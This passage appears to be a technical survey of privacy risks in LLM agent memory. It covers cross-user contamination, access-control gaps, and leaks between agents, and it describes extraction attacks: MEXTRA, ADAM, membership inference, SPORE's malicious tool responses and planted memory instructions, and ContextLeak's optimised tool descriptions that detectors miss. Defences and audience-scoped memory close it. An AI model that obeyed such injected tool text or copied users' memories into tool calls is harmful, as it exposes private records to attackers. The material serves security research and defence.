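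EHRAgent's records also contain code, which the cleaning step doesn't fully sanitise. It can delete the sentence asking for whole numbers but leave the rounding function in the stored query. When the agent later uses that query as a template, it copies the function too. Contamination after cleaning therefore depends on how much the agent copies. The transformation rules for the two databases were similar, but cleaning reduced the contamination rate for these rules to 7% on eICU and only to 47% on MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's more complex structure. It has 17 tables, and more than half of the queries need at least three joins, which makes it harder for the agent to write a query from scratch.

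A procedural rule is even harder to remove. A more thorough cleaner could in principle find and delete a rounding rule, which occupies one function call, or a special meaning of "recent", which may occupy one clause. But a procedural rule determines the order in which the query joins tables and which intermediate totals it computes, so no single line contains it. On MIMIC-III, cleaning lowered the procedural rate only from 44% to 41%.

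The users could not easily have noticed most of these errors. On eICU without cleaning, the agent presented a wrong answer as correct in 98% of the failures and gave no answer in the other 2%. On the more complex MIMIC-III, contaminated queries crashed or returned no results more often, and the agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures.

Filtering by owner would prevent this contamination, but it would also prevent Bob from using a search that Alice had already worked out. Yang and colleagues would allow some transfer between users, but they suggest storing the user, task and scope with each item and having the agent check an item again before reusing it for someone else.

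### One read path without a check

Memory software often offers several ways to read the same store, such as a search by meaning and a fetch by identifier. Each has its own code, so each has to apply the access rules separately.

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in MemClaw, a memory service their group built and runs. MemClaw divides each tenant's agents into groups called fleets, and a memory may be open to the whole tenant, one fleet or one agent. Agents also have trust levels. An agent at level 1 may write to its own fleet, but it needs level 2 to read another fleet's memories.

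On 30 May 2026, the researchers gave an agent a level-1 credential and had it request a memory from another fleet by identifier. The gateway recognised the agent and attached its identity to the request. The function that handles such requests looked up the row, confirmed that the tenant was right, and returned the memory. It ignored the agent's identity, fleet and trust level, as well as the scope of the row. The rule should have been

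$$\text{return } m \text{ to } a \iff \text{tenant}(a) = \text{tenant}(m) \;\text{ and }\; \text{permitted}(a, m)$$

where $a$ is the agent, $m$ is the memory, and "permitted" covers fleet, scope and trust level. The function evaluated only the first half.

While this gap existed, anyone in the tenant who had a memory's identifier could read the corresponding row. An agent could do this without looking for a gap. If another agent included the identifier in a message about a task, fetching that memory would be a reasonable next step.

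The group closed the gap on 31 May by adding the search path's existing filter to the function. In a larger test that day, level-1 agents received none of the 36 memories they requested from other fleets, and level-2 agents received all 36. The evidence for the original gap is weaker, since it consists of a small test on one day and a reading of the code, and nobody can repeat the test on the repaired service.

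Search leaked notes even though it had a filter. The researchers set up four fleets of six agents, and one agent in each fleet wrote one note to share with its fleet and one private note. All 24 agents then searched for all eight notes, using each note's own text as the query. In 164 of the 192 searches, the agent had no right to the note, but it got the note in 72 of them (43.9%). Search also failed to return the note in 4 of the 28 cases where the agent was entitled to it. Only 20 of the forbidden searches were for a private note within the agent's own fleet, so at least 52 of the 72 leaks were between fleets. In a separate test of the same service, agents from other fleets made 80 searches and got nothing they shouldn't have, so 43.9% may not be typical.

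AgentMemory, another memory system, failed a test of isolation between users in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval*. A later issue report found that its shared search function didn't filter by the agent's scope. When a shared function lacks this filter, every feature that uses it can leak memories, even if the programmer added a filter to each feature.

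Web engineers call the fetch-by-identifier fault an insecure direct object reference. It can let someone change data as well as read it. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, describes a reviewer of one agent's memories who supplies the identifier of another agent's memory. Without a further check, the reviewer could approve, reject, delete or merge that memory. The *memorywire* software now makes the change only if the identifier and the agent match the same row, and its error message doesn't reveal which of the two was wrong.

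### Messages and files between agents

An agent that delegates work has to give the other agent the information it needs, and it is easiest to pass on everything. El Yagoubi and colleagues, whose audit found the scheduling agent that forwarded a patient's complete medical record, also reviewed the frameworks developers use to build such systems. In CrewAI, messages between agents carry the full context of the task, and in MetaGPT, every agent in a workflow can see all the others' messages.

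To measure the effect, the researchers built 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario lists its sensitive fields and which of them the task requires. For instance, a scheduling agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. A coordinating agent divided the work among other agents. Tests with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, produced 4,979 valid runs. The researchers detected leaks by searching for planted markers, extracting structured fields and asking a model to judge the text.

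| Where sensitive data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, several agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, several agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these three places, several agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the work made the final output cleaner, but more runs leaked somewhere. Subtracting the final-output rate from the last row gives

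$$68.9\% - 27.2\% = 41.7\%$$

which is the share of runs that leaked only inside the system. Someone who checked only final outputs would have approved these runs, which make up about three fifths of all the runs with a leak.

These figures depend on a strict definition. The benchmark counts an unnecessary field in an internal message as a leak even if both agents serve the same person and nobody else reads the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this by arguing that systems log and store internal data, which infrastructure providers or intruders might then reach. But the 68.8% can include runs in which no information reached the wrong person. The models in the study are also from 2024.

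PiSAs, by Gupta and colleagues, comes closer to that question because it records which users may see each fact. Its 265 scenarios cover nine kinds of workplace decision. In one, a hospital coordinator must decide how to discharge a patient. The physician knows whether the patient is stable, the physiotherapist knows how well the patient walks, and the social worker knows about support at home. The coordinator may need all three facts to decide, but the people involved also know facts that aren't needed for the decision. Every task can be solved correctly without violating anyone's privacy.

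The researchers gave each user an agent that started with only that user's information. The agents either wrote to each other directly or sent everything through a coordinator. Without memory, when the agents wrote to each other directly, between 10.2% and 33.6% of the facts that a user should not have seen reached that user's agent, depending on the model. With a coordinator, the range was 10.8% to 25.0%. A fact counted as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, so the chance of a leak in a single run is lower.

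Separate agents also passed on less of what the task required. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent with access to everything gathered 97.0% of the necessary facts, while separate agents writing directly gathered 53.9%. Some of the protection therefore comes from agents sharing less information overall.

Memory offset some of this loss. With private memory stores and a shared one, the GPT-5.6 Sol agents found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. Under the strictest privacy instruction, the share of inappropriate facts in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%. But the share of facts that reached the wrong user's agent by any route rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strict the instruction was.

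An agent that mistakenly saves a private fact to the shared store exposes it to the whole team, whereas a message reaches only one recipient. Someone who monitored only the messages would have concluded that memory improved privacy. The test may still understate the problem because its memory lasts for only one run, so a fact that an agent obtained properly in one task could not turn up in a later one.

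Files carry information between users less directly. Suppose Alice leaves a half-finished loan application named "form" in the firm's shared folder. Bob asks the assistant to sort the invoices, and the assistant opens the file to see what it is. When the run ends, the harness consolidates the run's record, including the file's contents, and stores Alice's income as a fact in Bob's memory or in the common store. Even a correct ownership check may fail here, because the harness obtained the fact while working for Bob and would naturally record him as its owner.

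*Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test for this route. The researchers invent a personality for each user and plant that user's private facts in ordinary-looking files in the agent's working folder. They measure how often the agent opens such a file, and whether a planted fact reaches the record that goes to the memory writer, the user's own memory, or another user's memory. Measuring each stage separately shows where a fact could have been stopped. Which facts count as private varies by user, because the researchers take the labels from people's answers to a privacy survey, so a fixed list of sensitive topics would be wrong for some users.

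### Exposures in deployed services

Services have shown users each other's data even when no agent memory was involved. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI blamed a bug in an open-source library that connected its servers to a cache, a temporary store for frequently used data. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer could stay in the connection and be returned for the next request. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

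ChatGPT had no persistent memory at the time, so agent memory was not the cause. The case is still relevant to memory stores because the servers requested the right data but received another user's, so filtering the requests would not have helped. OpenAI added a check that data returned from the cache matched the user who requested it, similar to the check on returned results in *MemLeak*.

In June 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, told customers about a bug in a connector that gives AI tools access to their Asana data. The bug could have exposed one organisation's information to the connector's users in other organisations. Asana had discovered it on 4 June, about a month after introducing the connector. The data came from project records stored in Asana, and the company attributed the exposure to the connector, not to an agent's memory.

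Agent memory caused the May 2026 gap in MemClaw. The service's operators found the gap using test notes in a newly created tenant and disclosed it themselves. Their tests don't show whether any customer's agent had read another fleet's memories before the fix.

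## How an attacker extracts stored memory

Nobody in the leaks described so far was trying to obtain the information. An attacker can exploit the same two facts: the harness searches the store when a request arrives, and the agent passes on much of what enters its context. How much the attacker gets depends on their position. Someone with an account on a shared agent can send it requests and read the answers. The developer of a tool the agent calls decides what the tool returns, and also receives whatever the agent sends it. Someone who already suspects a particular fact only has to find out whether the agent has stored it.

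### Requests to a shared store

Suppose Carol's firm takes on a temporary worker, Dan, and gives him an account with the assistant. Dan can't open the memory store, but he can read what the assistant has stored for his colleagues if he can get it to repeat the notes his requests retrieve.

In February 2025, Wang, He and colleagues described this attack, which they call MEXTRA, in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*. They attacked a shopping agent and EHRAgent, the hospital agent in Yang and colleagues' tests. Both retrieve past queries and their solutions as examples for new tasks. Let $M$ be a store of $m$ records and $E_k(q, M)$ the $k$ records whose queries are most similar to a new query $q$. After $n$ attacking queries $\tilde q_1, \dots, \tilde q_n$ the harness has retrieved

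$$R = \bigcup_{j=1}^{n} E_k(\tilde q_j, M), \qquad |R| \le \min(nk,\, m)$$

and the attacker obtains whatever part of $R$ also appears in the agent's output.

The agent normally returns something other than the records it retrieves. EHRAgent returns the result of the code it writes, and the shopping agent acts on a website, so the attacker has to ask for the records in a form that the particular agent can deliver. The queries also have to differ from each other, since thirty versions of one question would retrieve mostly the same $k$ records each time.

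With GPT-4o as the model and 200 records in the store, 30 attacking queries yielded 50 distinct private queries from EHRAgent, which retrieved four records at a time. The same number of attacking queries yielded 26 from the shopping agent, which retrieved three at a time. Dividing by the number of places that the retriever filled gives the efficiency of each attack:

$$\frac{50}{30 \times 4} \approx 0.42 \qquad\qquad \frac{26}{30 \times 3} \approx 0.29$$

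It helps to compare this with chance. If each query had retrieved four records at random and the agent had returned them all, the expected number of distinct records would be

$$200\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{4}{200}\right)^{30}\right) \approx 91$$

The attack on EHRAgent extracted a little over half of that. The rest of the places went to records the attacker already had or records the agent retrieved but didn't return.

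The same formula gives about 46 extracted records for a store of 50 and about 107 for a store of 500, so a larger store leaks more records but a smaller share of its contents. Wang and colleagues also extracted more records from larger stores.

The attack also extracted more when the harness ranked records by edit distance than when it used cosine similarity. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. It depends heavily on length, so an attacker who knows nothing about the records can reach different ones by varying the length of the queries. Under cosine similarity, the queries have to differ in meaning to do this, so the attacker needs some idea of what other users talk about.

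Neither agent separated users or sessions, so the results don't describe a current product that keeps each user's records apart. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tests 2026 models, but with a different kind of attack. It targets an agent's memory through social interaction, which is closer to memory poisoning than to MEXTRA. With a memory system called Hindsight, it reports privacy leakage of 50.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 74.0% for Qwen3.8-Max. These figures can't be compared with MEXTRA's because they measure how often attacks succeed rather than the share of a store that was extracted. Two of the three rival attacks in the same test scored 0% on both GPT-5.6 models, so a model that completely resists one method may still fail against another.

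### Queries that adapt to the answers

Dan would do better if each answer helped him to choose the next question. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) automate this in *ADAM*. Their attack uses the agent's answers to estimate how the contents of the store are distributed, and then picks queries with the help of entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. After several answers about Harlow, another question about him will probably bring back notes Dan has already seen. Dan can expect to learn more from a question on a subject he hasn't tried, because the answer is harder to predict.

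Lyu and colleagues report success rates of up to 100%. Lin and colleagues explain that an attempt succeeds if it recovers at least one record the attacker hadn't seen before. Thirty attempts that each recovered one new record would therefore score 100% but yield only 15% of a 200-record store. MEXTRA extracted 25% of EHRAgent's store with thirty queries, but that figure is a share of records and the success rate is a share of attempts, so comparing them doesn't show which attack extracts more.

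Attackers can also extract information other than stored records. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes MASLEAK, an attack on groups of cooperating agents that recovers their standing instructions and maps which agents communicate with each other. The survey adds that an attacker may also reach previous users' data when agents inherit memory from earlier versions.

### Confirming a suspicion

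Sometimes the attacker already suspects a fact and wants to confirm it. If Harlow's manager had heard a rumour about March, proof that the firm's assistant had stored the sentence would be nearly as useful as the sentence itself. Security researchers use the term membership inference for attacks that try to determine whether a private collection contains a particular record.

Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, apply membership inference to chat agents with memory. Under their main definition, a candidate statement $x$ is a member only if it is identical to a stored memory item, so the attacker must have the exact wording. The researchers call this a strict assumption, but they chose the definition because it leaves no doubt about which answers are correct.

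Simply asking the agent whether $x$ is true works badly, for two reasons. The agent may infer $x$ from related memories, and the model may know or guess it from its training. Chen and colleagues instead have a language model turn $x$ into several questions about its details. For a note about a purchase, one question might ask what the person bought, another when, and another in which shop. Each also asks how the agent knows. An agent that has the note can answer them all and give a source, while one that is guessing usually gets only the general questions right. A second model scores how well each answer $r_i$ to question $q_i$ matches the candidate, and the attacker averages the scores:

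$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{match}(x, q_i, r_i)$$

If $s(x)$ reaches a threshold, the attacker concludes that the agent has stored $x$.

The researchers tested the attack on two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with three collections of conversations and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. With the threshold set so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the facts the agent had not stored, it identified between 45.2% and 91.4% of the stored facts. An earlier method that uses explicit judgement questions identified no stored facts in four of the six tests.

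The attack's usefulness depends on how plausible the attacker's suspicion already was. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 candidate facts, of which the agent has stored 10. At the weakest result, the attack correctly flags about 4.5 of the 10 stored facts and wrongly flags about 9.9 of the other 990, so roughly two thirds of its hits are wrong. Even at the best result, slightly more than half of the hits are wrong. A hit is much more likely to be correct when the attacker tests a single well-founded rumour, because it adds to evidence the attacker already had.

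Chen and colleagues define agent memory as a store that belongs to one user, and one of their example attackers is a regular user who sees only the agent's answers. If the harness keeps users apart, this attacker can test only their own memory, so the attack requires a shared store or the use of somebody else's account. The strongest attacker that Chen and colleagues describe is an internal developer with debugging logs and retrieval traces, who can see the memory items that the agent retrieves and hardly needs a statistical test when one of them matches.

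### A tool that reads one user's memory

If the harness searches only the requester's own records, Dan's queries can return only what Dan told the assistant. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, accept that one user then cannot extract another's records. Their attack, SPORE, works through a tool that the victim's own agent calls, which leaves the separation between users intact.

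Suppose Alice's assistant uses an outside service to convert currencies. In many memory systems, when the service returns its answer, the harness searches Alice's memory for similar notes. The service's developer can exploit this by returning text about, for example, suppliers instead of an exchange rate. The harness then places Alice's notes about suppliers in the context. Every ownership check passes because both the notes and the session belong to Alice. If the assistant includes those notes in a later call to the service, the developer receives them.

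In a simple version of the attack, each tool response contains some text on the subject of interest and an instruction to send back what the agent has retrieved. This works poorly. The harness converts the whole response into one embedding, so the instruction pulls every search towards the same region of the store, and different subjects bring back overlapping records. The tool can also act only when the agent calls it, and harnesses limit tool calls, typically to between 5 and 20 per request.

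SPORE separates the instruction from the subject. The tool's first response contains only the instruction, which stays in the session history. Later responses contain only subjects $a_1, a_2, \dots$, each of which now retrieves the records closest to it. The choice of subjects becomes a coverage problem, in which the attacker maximises the number of distinct records retrieved:

$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_N} \left|\, \bigcup_{t=1}^{N} E_k(a_t, M) \,\right|$$

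The attack alternates between subjects near the edge of what it has already found and subjects far from all of it, switching when one approach stops producing new records. Before the limit on calls ends the run, the tool can leave text that leads the agent to call it again during later requests. That text may be stored in the session history or in persistent memory, where it is memory poisoning used for extraction.

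Gao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and filled a victim's memory with 200 medical records. Each retrieval returned three records. The table shows how much of the memory reached the tool.

| How Alice would be using the tool | Requests that need the tool | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly | 200 | 80.0% |
| Once per session, then other requests in that session | 1 | 14.0% |
| | 5 | 25.0% |
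| | 20 | 47.0% |
| Once, then 200 everyday requests in new sessions | 1 | 76.5% |

The 80.0% is an upper bound, since few people use one outside service 200 times while its developer is attacking them. The 76.5% needs only one use, but the later requests concerned the same routine subject as the text left in memory, and the rate fell to 42.0% when they had little to do with that subject. With frequent use, MEXTRA's method of choosing queries obtained only 3.0% through the same tool, and the best rival method obtained 30.0%.

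An attacker can extract more when the agent retrieves more items from memory. As the number retrieved, $k$, rose from 2 to 6, the extraction rate with frequent use rose from about 60% to 90.5%. A memory system that controls retrieval and summarises what it retrieves reduced the rate to 55.0%. Gao and colleagues also tested two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, using Mem0 as the memory and test data instead of real users' records. Extraction rates ranged from 29.5% to 67.5% and exceeded 50% in three of the six tests.

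Victims would have had some chance to notice. In the test with frequent use, the agent answered the user's question properly in 61.5% of requests and otherwise returned an error or answered something else. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a single use of the tool, it answered properly in 98.0% of requests.

When many people use the same malicious tool, its developer can also sort the stolen records by person. Some platforms have the agent give a service an access token that identifies the user. A developer who requires this token receives the user's identity along with the records.

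An attacker may not need an installed tool. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes an attack called Memory Heist, in which instructions hidden in a web page lead a browsing agent to reveal data about its user. The article promotes Tencent's scanner, so it is weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

### When the description is enough

SPORE's tool steers the agent through its responses. A tool can also influence the agent before the agent calls it, through its name and description in the prompt. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses this influence.

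Jia and colleagues target the agent's current context, not its memory store. They tested the attack on the user's prompt, the conversation history and the list of installed tools. The attack succeeds if the agent chooses the malicious tool and includes the context in the call, and the tool's code then forwards what it receives. Earlier attacks had worked on the choice of tool and on the code, whereas Jia and colleagues concentrated on what the agent puts in the call, which the tool's code can't control.

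They trained a language model to write tool names and descriptions. An agent then received each candidate description together with a simulated user's context $C$. The training reward was

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{sim}(C, A) & \text{if the agent chose the tool} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the text that the agent put in the call, and sim rises as $A$ gets closer to $C$ in wording and length. For lists of tools, it was the share of tool names that $A$ contained. The descriptions that did well contain no open command to hand over data. They present the tool as a normal starting point for every task, and the context as something that it needs in order to work correctly.

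The researchers trained the model against agents running Qwen-3-8B, then tested its tools on other models. The similarity scores include only cases where the agent chose the tool, and a score of 1 means an exact copy.

| Agent's model | Chose the tool (prompt attack) | Similarity | Chose the tool (history attack) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 0.98 | 65% | 0.90 |
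| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 0.91 | 65% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 0.95 | 67% | 0.91 |

An agent that chooses such a tool hands over the prompt almost word for word. Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow descriptions more faithfully. The evidence is mixed, since GPT-5-mini chose the tool more often than GPT-5.1 in the prompt attack but slightly less often in the history attack.

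In a separate test with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, and the similarity in those cases was 0.77. The malicious tool was one of 20 in this test, whereas the simulated users in training had only three to five other tools. In the main experiments, more competing tools also weakened the attack when the target was the tool list. The lower selection rate may therefore be due to the longer list of tools as much as to the model.

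ContextLeak extracts what is in the context at one moment, while SPORE extracts memories from a store over many calls. Retrieved memories are also part of the context, so if the harness has just fetched Alice's note about March, an agent that copies its context into a tool call could send the note too.

Both attacks require a user or administrator to have connected the malicious tool. This is a weaker safeguard than it seems because, under SPORE's threat model, the developer can change the tool's behaviour on the server after people have installed it.

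### Defences and what they cost

Separating users stops MEXTRA and similar queries, but it doesn't stop a malicious tool, which operates inside the victim's own scope. Restricting the tool's access to files doesn't help much either, because the agent itself reads the records from the memory store and sends them.

Gao and colleagues tested two defences against SPORE in the setting with frequent use. Extraction fell from 80.0% to 54.0% with a language model that looked for injected instructions in tool responses and neutralised them, and to 32.5% with a rule in the system prompt against sending private data. The same rule cut extraction by the best rival attack from 30.0% to 1.5%, so a developer who tested only older attacks would have thought the problem almost solved. SPORE did better because its designers used automated search to find instructions that get past such rules.

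Detectors did worse against ContextLeak. Four of them examined 200 malicious and 200 ordinary tool descriptions. They flagged at most 2% of the ordinary descriptions but missed 97% to 100% of the malicious ones. One detector was a scanner made for this type of tool. It can also analyse a tool's code, but the code here was harmless and the attack was entirely in the description.

Another approach is to train the agent's model to ignore instructions from untrusted text. Jia and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama model with three versions trained this way, and also measured how well each used tools when there was no attack.

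| Model | Chose the malicious tool (prompt attack) | Chose the correct tool (no attack) | Quality of arguments, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43% | 18% | 3.55 |
| StruQ | 8% | 15% | 2.83 |
| SecAlign | 10% | 17% | 2.57 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 42% | 17% | 3.30 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that StruQ and SecAlign appear robust mainly because they weaken the model's tool use. Their figures only partly support this. The quality of arguments fell by 20% and 28%, but the rate of choosing the correct tool fell by only three points and one point, while the rate of choosing the malicious tool fell by more than 30 points. The larger problem is that the original model chose correctly in only 18% of cases. Qwen-3.5-9B managed 58%, and nobody tested how much these defences would weaken tool use in a model that good.

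Gao and colleagues prefer to enforce limits outside the language model. The platform would classify memory records by sensitivity and give each tool only the records within its scope. A program that compares labels isn't affected by persuasive wording, so SPORE's optimised instructions wouldn't get past it. They propose this but don't measure how well it works. The platform could keep medical records from a currency converter, but a malicious tool for booking medical appointments may legitimately need some of them and could extract those.

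A harness could also search memory using only the user's own words, not a tool's response. The developer of a malicious tool then couldn't choose which records come up, though the agent might still send whatever Alice's request had retrieved. This restriction would also prevent some useful recall. If a tool reports that Harlow's warehouse has closed, Alice may well want the assistant to remember the other supplier she once mentioned.

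Some designs try to make the stolen text less valuable. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, which replaces sensitive phrases with typed placeholders on the user's device and keeps the key there. When a tool receives such a record, the text reveals that it mentions a diagnosis, for example, but not which one. This protection is lost if the device restores the real value before the agent calls the tool, as it sometimes must when a clinic needs real details to book an appointment.

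Checking the arguments of each call has the same problem. Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent could look for sensitive context before it sends anything, but they see a trade-off between security and usefulness. A check that blocked all copied context would also block Alice's travel bookings, because the travel service needs her destination and dates. A looser check requires judging how much information each service needs, as in the case of the secretary agent that mentioned heart surgery in a flight booking.

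## Scoped memory and what it guarantees

Alice's note about March reached Bob because nothing between the memory store and the model compared the note's scope with the person asking. The harness could make that comparison in four places. It could keep separate stores, filter the search, check the finished context before calling the model, or filter what the model writes.

### From separate stores to a check on the context

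With separate stores, Bob's requests search a database that contains none of Alice's notes, so a search can't return them even if someone forgot to filter by user. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes SEAGENT, a system that keeps a separate context, memory and set of tool responses for each user. The paper claims non-interference, meaning that one user's actions and data can't affect what the agent does for another. But Bob also loses anything he could properly have learned from Alice's work. According to Du, current multi-agent frameworks either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which stops knowledge from passing between them.

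An ownership filter keeps all memories in one store and adds a condition to every search. Mem0 works this way, as Gao and colleagues explain in their survey of memory products. It labels memories by user, agent, session and application, keeps them in the same physical storage, and returns only those whose labels match the query. ChatGPT and Claude bind each memory to a user's account.

It matters whether the harness filters before or after it ranks the notes. Take the store with 40 notes about Harlow, 36 from Alice and 4 from Bob. If the harness picks the best five and then removes Alice's, Bob may get nothing. Supposing that ownership has no bearing on rank, the chance of that is

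$$\binom{36}{5} \Big/ \binom{40}{5} \approx 0.57$$

If the harness removes Alice's notes before the search, Bob gets all four of his own. Margalit and colleagues list candidate search before policy filtering in the design behind MemClaw, so the search must return enough extra candidates to make up for those the filter removes. *AIM* (2026), a memory service for several agents and users, enforces access in the search index. It also automatically labels memories as private or shared, so even an exact filter may be acting on a wrong label.

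The harness can also check the assembled context just before it calls the model. This check covers every read path, including one where the programmer forgot the filter, as long as each item still has its label. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes context assembly among its checkpoints. The harness records which memories it recalled, and an ordinary program compares their stored labels with the policy.

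### Why an output filter comes after exposure

An output filter checks Bob's email after the model has read the note. By then the model may have used the plan in a search query or a message to another agent. The harness may also have saved the plan in Bob's session history, and consolidation can copy it from there into Bob's own memory. The filter also has to recognise the plan in whatever words the model chose. Harlow's manager would learn a good deal from "We are reviewing our suppliers this spring", even though it matches nothing in the note.

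An instruction in the prompt not to disclose other people's information also leaves the note in front of the model. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, distinguish asking a model to respect a boundary from enforcing one. They write the risk of a disclosure as

$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the forbidden text is still visible to the model, $p_{\text{open}}$ is the chance of disclosure when it is visible, and $p_{\text{closed}}$ is the chance when it isn't. With only an instruction, $q = 1$ and everything depends on how the model behaves. Suppose that $p_{\text{open}}$ is 10% and the harness removes the note in 99 of 100 cases. The risk falls to about 0.1%, because a model that never received the plan can disclose it only by guessing.

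An output filter that misses a share $r$ of disclosures multiplies this risk by $r$, so it is a useful second layer. Alpay and Alpay recommend both removal beforehand and validation afterwards. Many agents seem to have only the instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files agents load, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

### The audience rule

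A filter by owner has to treat each fact as somebody's property, which works badly for a remark made in a group. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, scopes each memory by its audience instead, the people present when the agent recorded it. A memory item $F$ may enter a conversation $C$ only if

$$V(C) \subseteq \text{Aud}(F)$$

where $V(C)$ is the set of people who can see the conversation now and $\text{Aud}(F)$ is the item's audience. In words, everyone who is here now was also there then. The harness reads both sets from the messaging service's data about participants, so neither depends on the model's judgement.

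Liu wrote the rule for a personal agent whose owner belongs to every audience. The firm's assistant serves three people equally, so this example leaves out the owner. Alice told the assistant about March in a private chat, so that fact's audience is {Alice}. Bob mentioned in a group chat with Alice that Harlow's driver can only deliver before ten, so that fact's audience is {Alice, Bob}.

| Later conversation | March plan, audience {Alice} | Delivery time, audience {Alice, Bob} |
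|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | Enters | Enters |
| Bob alone | Stays out | Enters |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | Stays out | Stays out |

Bob can recall in private what he heard in the group. He couldn't if each conversation had a separate store. The March plan stays out of the three-way chat even though Alice is in it, because Bob and Carol would see the reply.

Liu derives four properties from the rule. The proofs are short. Let $\text{Adm}(C)$ be the set of items that the rule admits to $C$.

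One-way confinement means that an admitted item never reaches anyone outside its audience. If $F$ is in $\text{Adm}(C)$, then by definition every viewer belongs to $\text{Aud}(F)$. Even one outside viewer makes the subset test fail, so nothing said to a narrow group can be shown to a wider one.

Smaller groups recall at least as much as larger ones that contain them. Suppose $V(C_1) \subseteq V(C_2)$ and the rule admits $F$ to the larger conversation, so that $V(C_2) \subseteq \text{Aud}(F)$. Then $V(C_1) \subseteq \text{Aud}(F)$ as well, and the rule admits $F$ to the smaller one. Therefore

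$$V(C_1) \subseteq V(C_2) \implies \text{Adm}(C_2) \subseteq \text{Adm}(C_1)$$

When the harness can't tell who is present, the public-only fallback sets $V(C) = U$, where $U$ is the set of all participants. Only items whose audience is also $U$ pass, and those are the public items. In a small system where the assistant knew only Alice, Bob and Carol, however, a remark made to all three would also have the audience $U$ and be treated as public. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), a follow-up published a month later, closes this gap by adding an anonymous participant who stands for any unidentified viewer and belongs only to public audiences.

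The harness limits who can see a planted item by setting its audience from the people present. If Dan, the temporary worker, plants a note while chatting with Bob, its audience is {Bob, Dan}. Even if Dan writes in the note that everyone may read it, it will never enter a conversation that includes Alice. This does not stop the note from being false, and Bob may well act on it. An item planted in a public channel could reach everyone.

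### Zero inclusions in 79 scenarios

Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, including people prying into other conversations, contradictory data about who was present, and planted content. The harness included every permitted fact and no forbidden facts in the contexts it assembled. In all 16 scenarios with uncertain viewers, it fell back to public items. A comparison version without the rule returned everything in each scenario, so it necessarily included forbidden facts in all 79.

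The zero was nearly as inevitable. An ordinary program compares two sets and leaves the item out if the test fails, so a forbidden fact can get in only through a coding error or a wrong label. The experiment therefore tests the implementation. It can't show how often the labels would be right in a real office, because the generator that wrote the conversations also supplied the correct audiences. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real conversations, zero failures in 79 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3.7%:

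$$1 - 0.05^{1/79} \approx 0.037$$

The follow-up gives much stronger evidence that the code is correct. Liu implemented the rule on two different databases and ran both versions on 10,000 synthetic histories. None of the 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item. The test suite also caught 71 versions of the software with deliberately inserted faults, such as a reversed subset test. These results make a coding error less likely, but a deployed agent would still have to work out for itself who is reading.

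In the original system, the harness applied the rule to recent messages, stored summaries and a knowledge graph, which links facts about people and things. Applying the rule to only one store also let no forbidden fact through, but it retained only 76 of the 79 permitted facts because the other three were in other stores. A direct lookup returned "not found" whether an item was missing or forbidden, whereas "access denied" would have confirmed that the item existed.

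### Summaries that mix audiences

A summary of several conversations may not have a defined audience. The knowledge graph in Liu's original system held summaries that combined facts from different audiences without recording where each fact came from. The harness couldn't check those facts one by one, so it withheld the summaries from everyone except the owner.

The follow-up gives a derived item the people common to all its sources:

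$$\text{Aud}(d) = \bigcap_{s \in S} \text{Aud}(s)$$

where $d$ is the derived item and $S$ is the set of sources. A summary of the March plan and the delivery time would have the audience {Alice}. Combining the audiences by union instead would give {Alice, Bob} and leak the plan. But if the harness merges the March plan with something Bob said in private, the intersection is empty and nobody can read the result. In Liu's design only the owner could. Where the sources can stay apart, the harness should therefore write one summary per audience.

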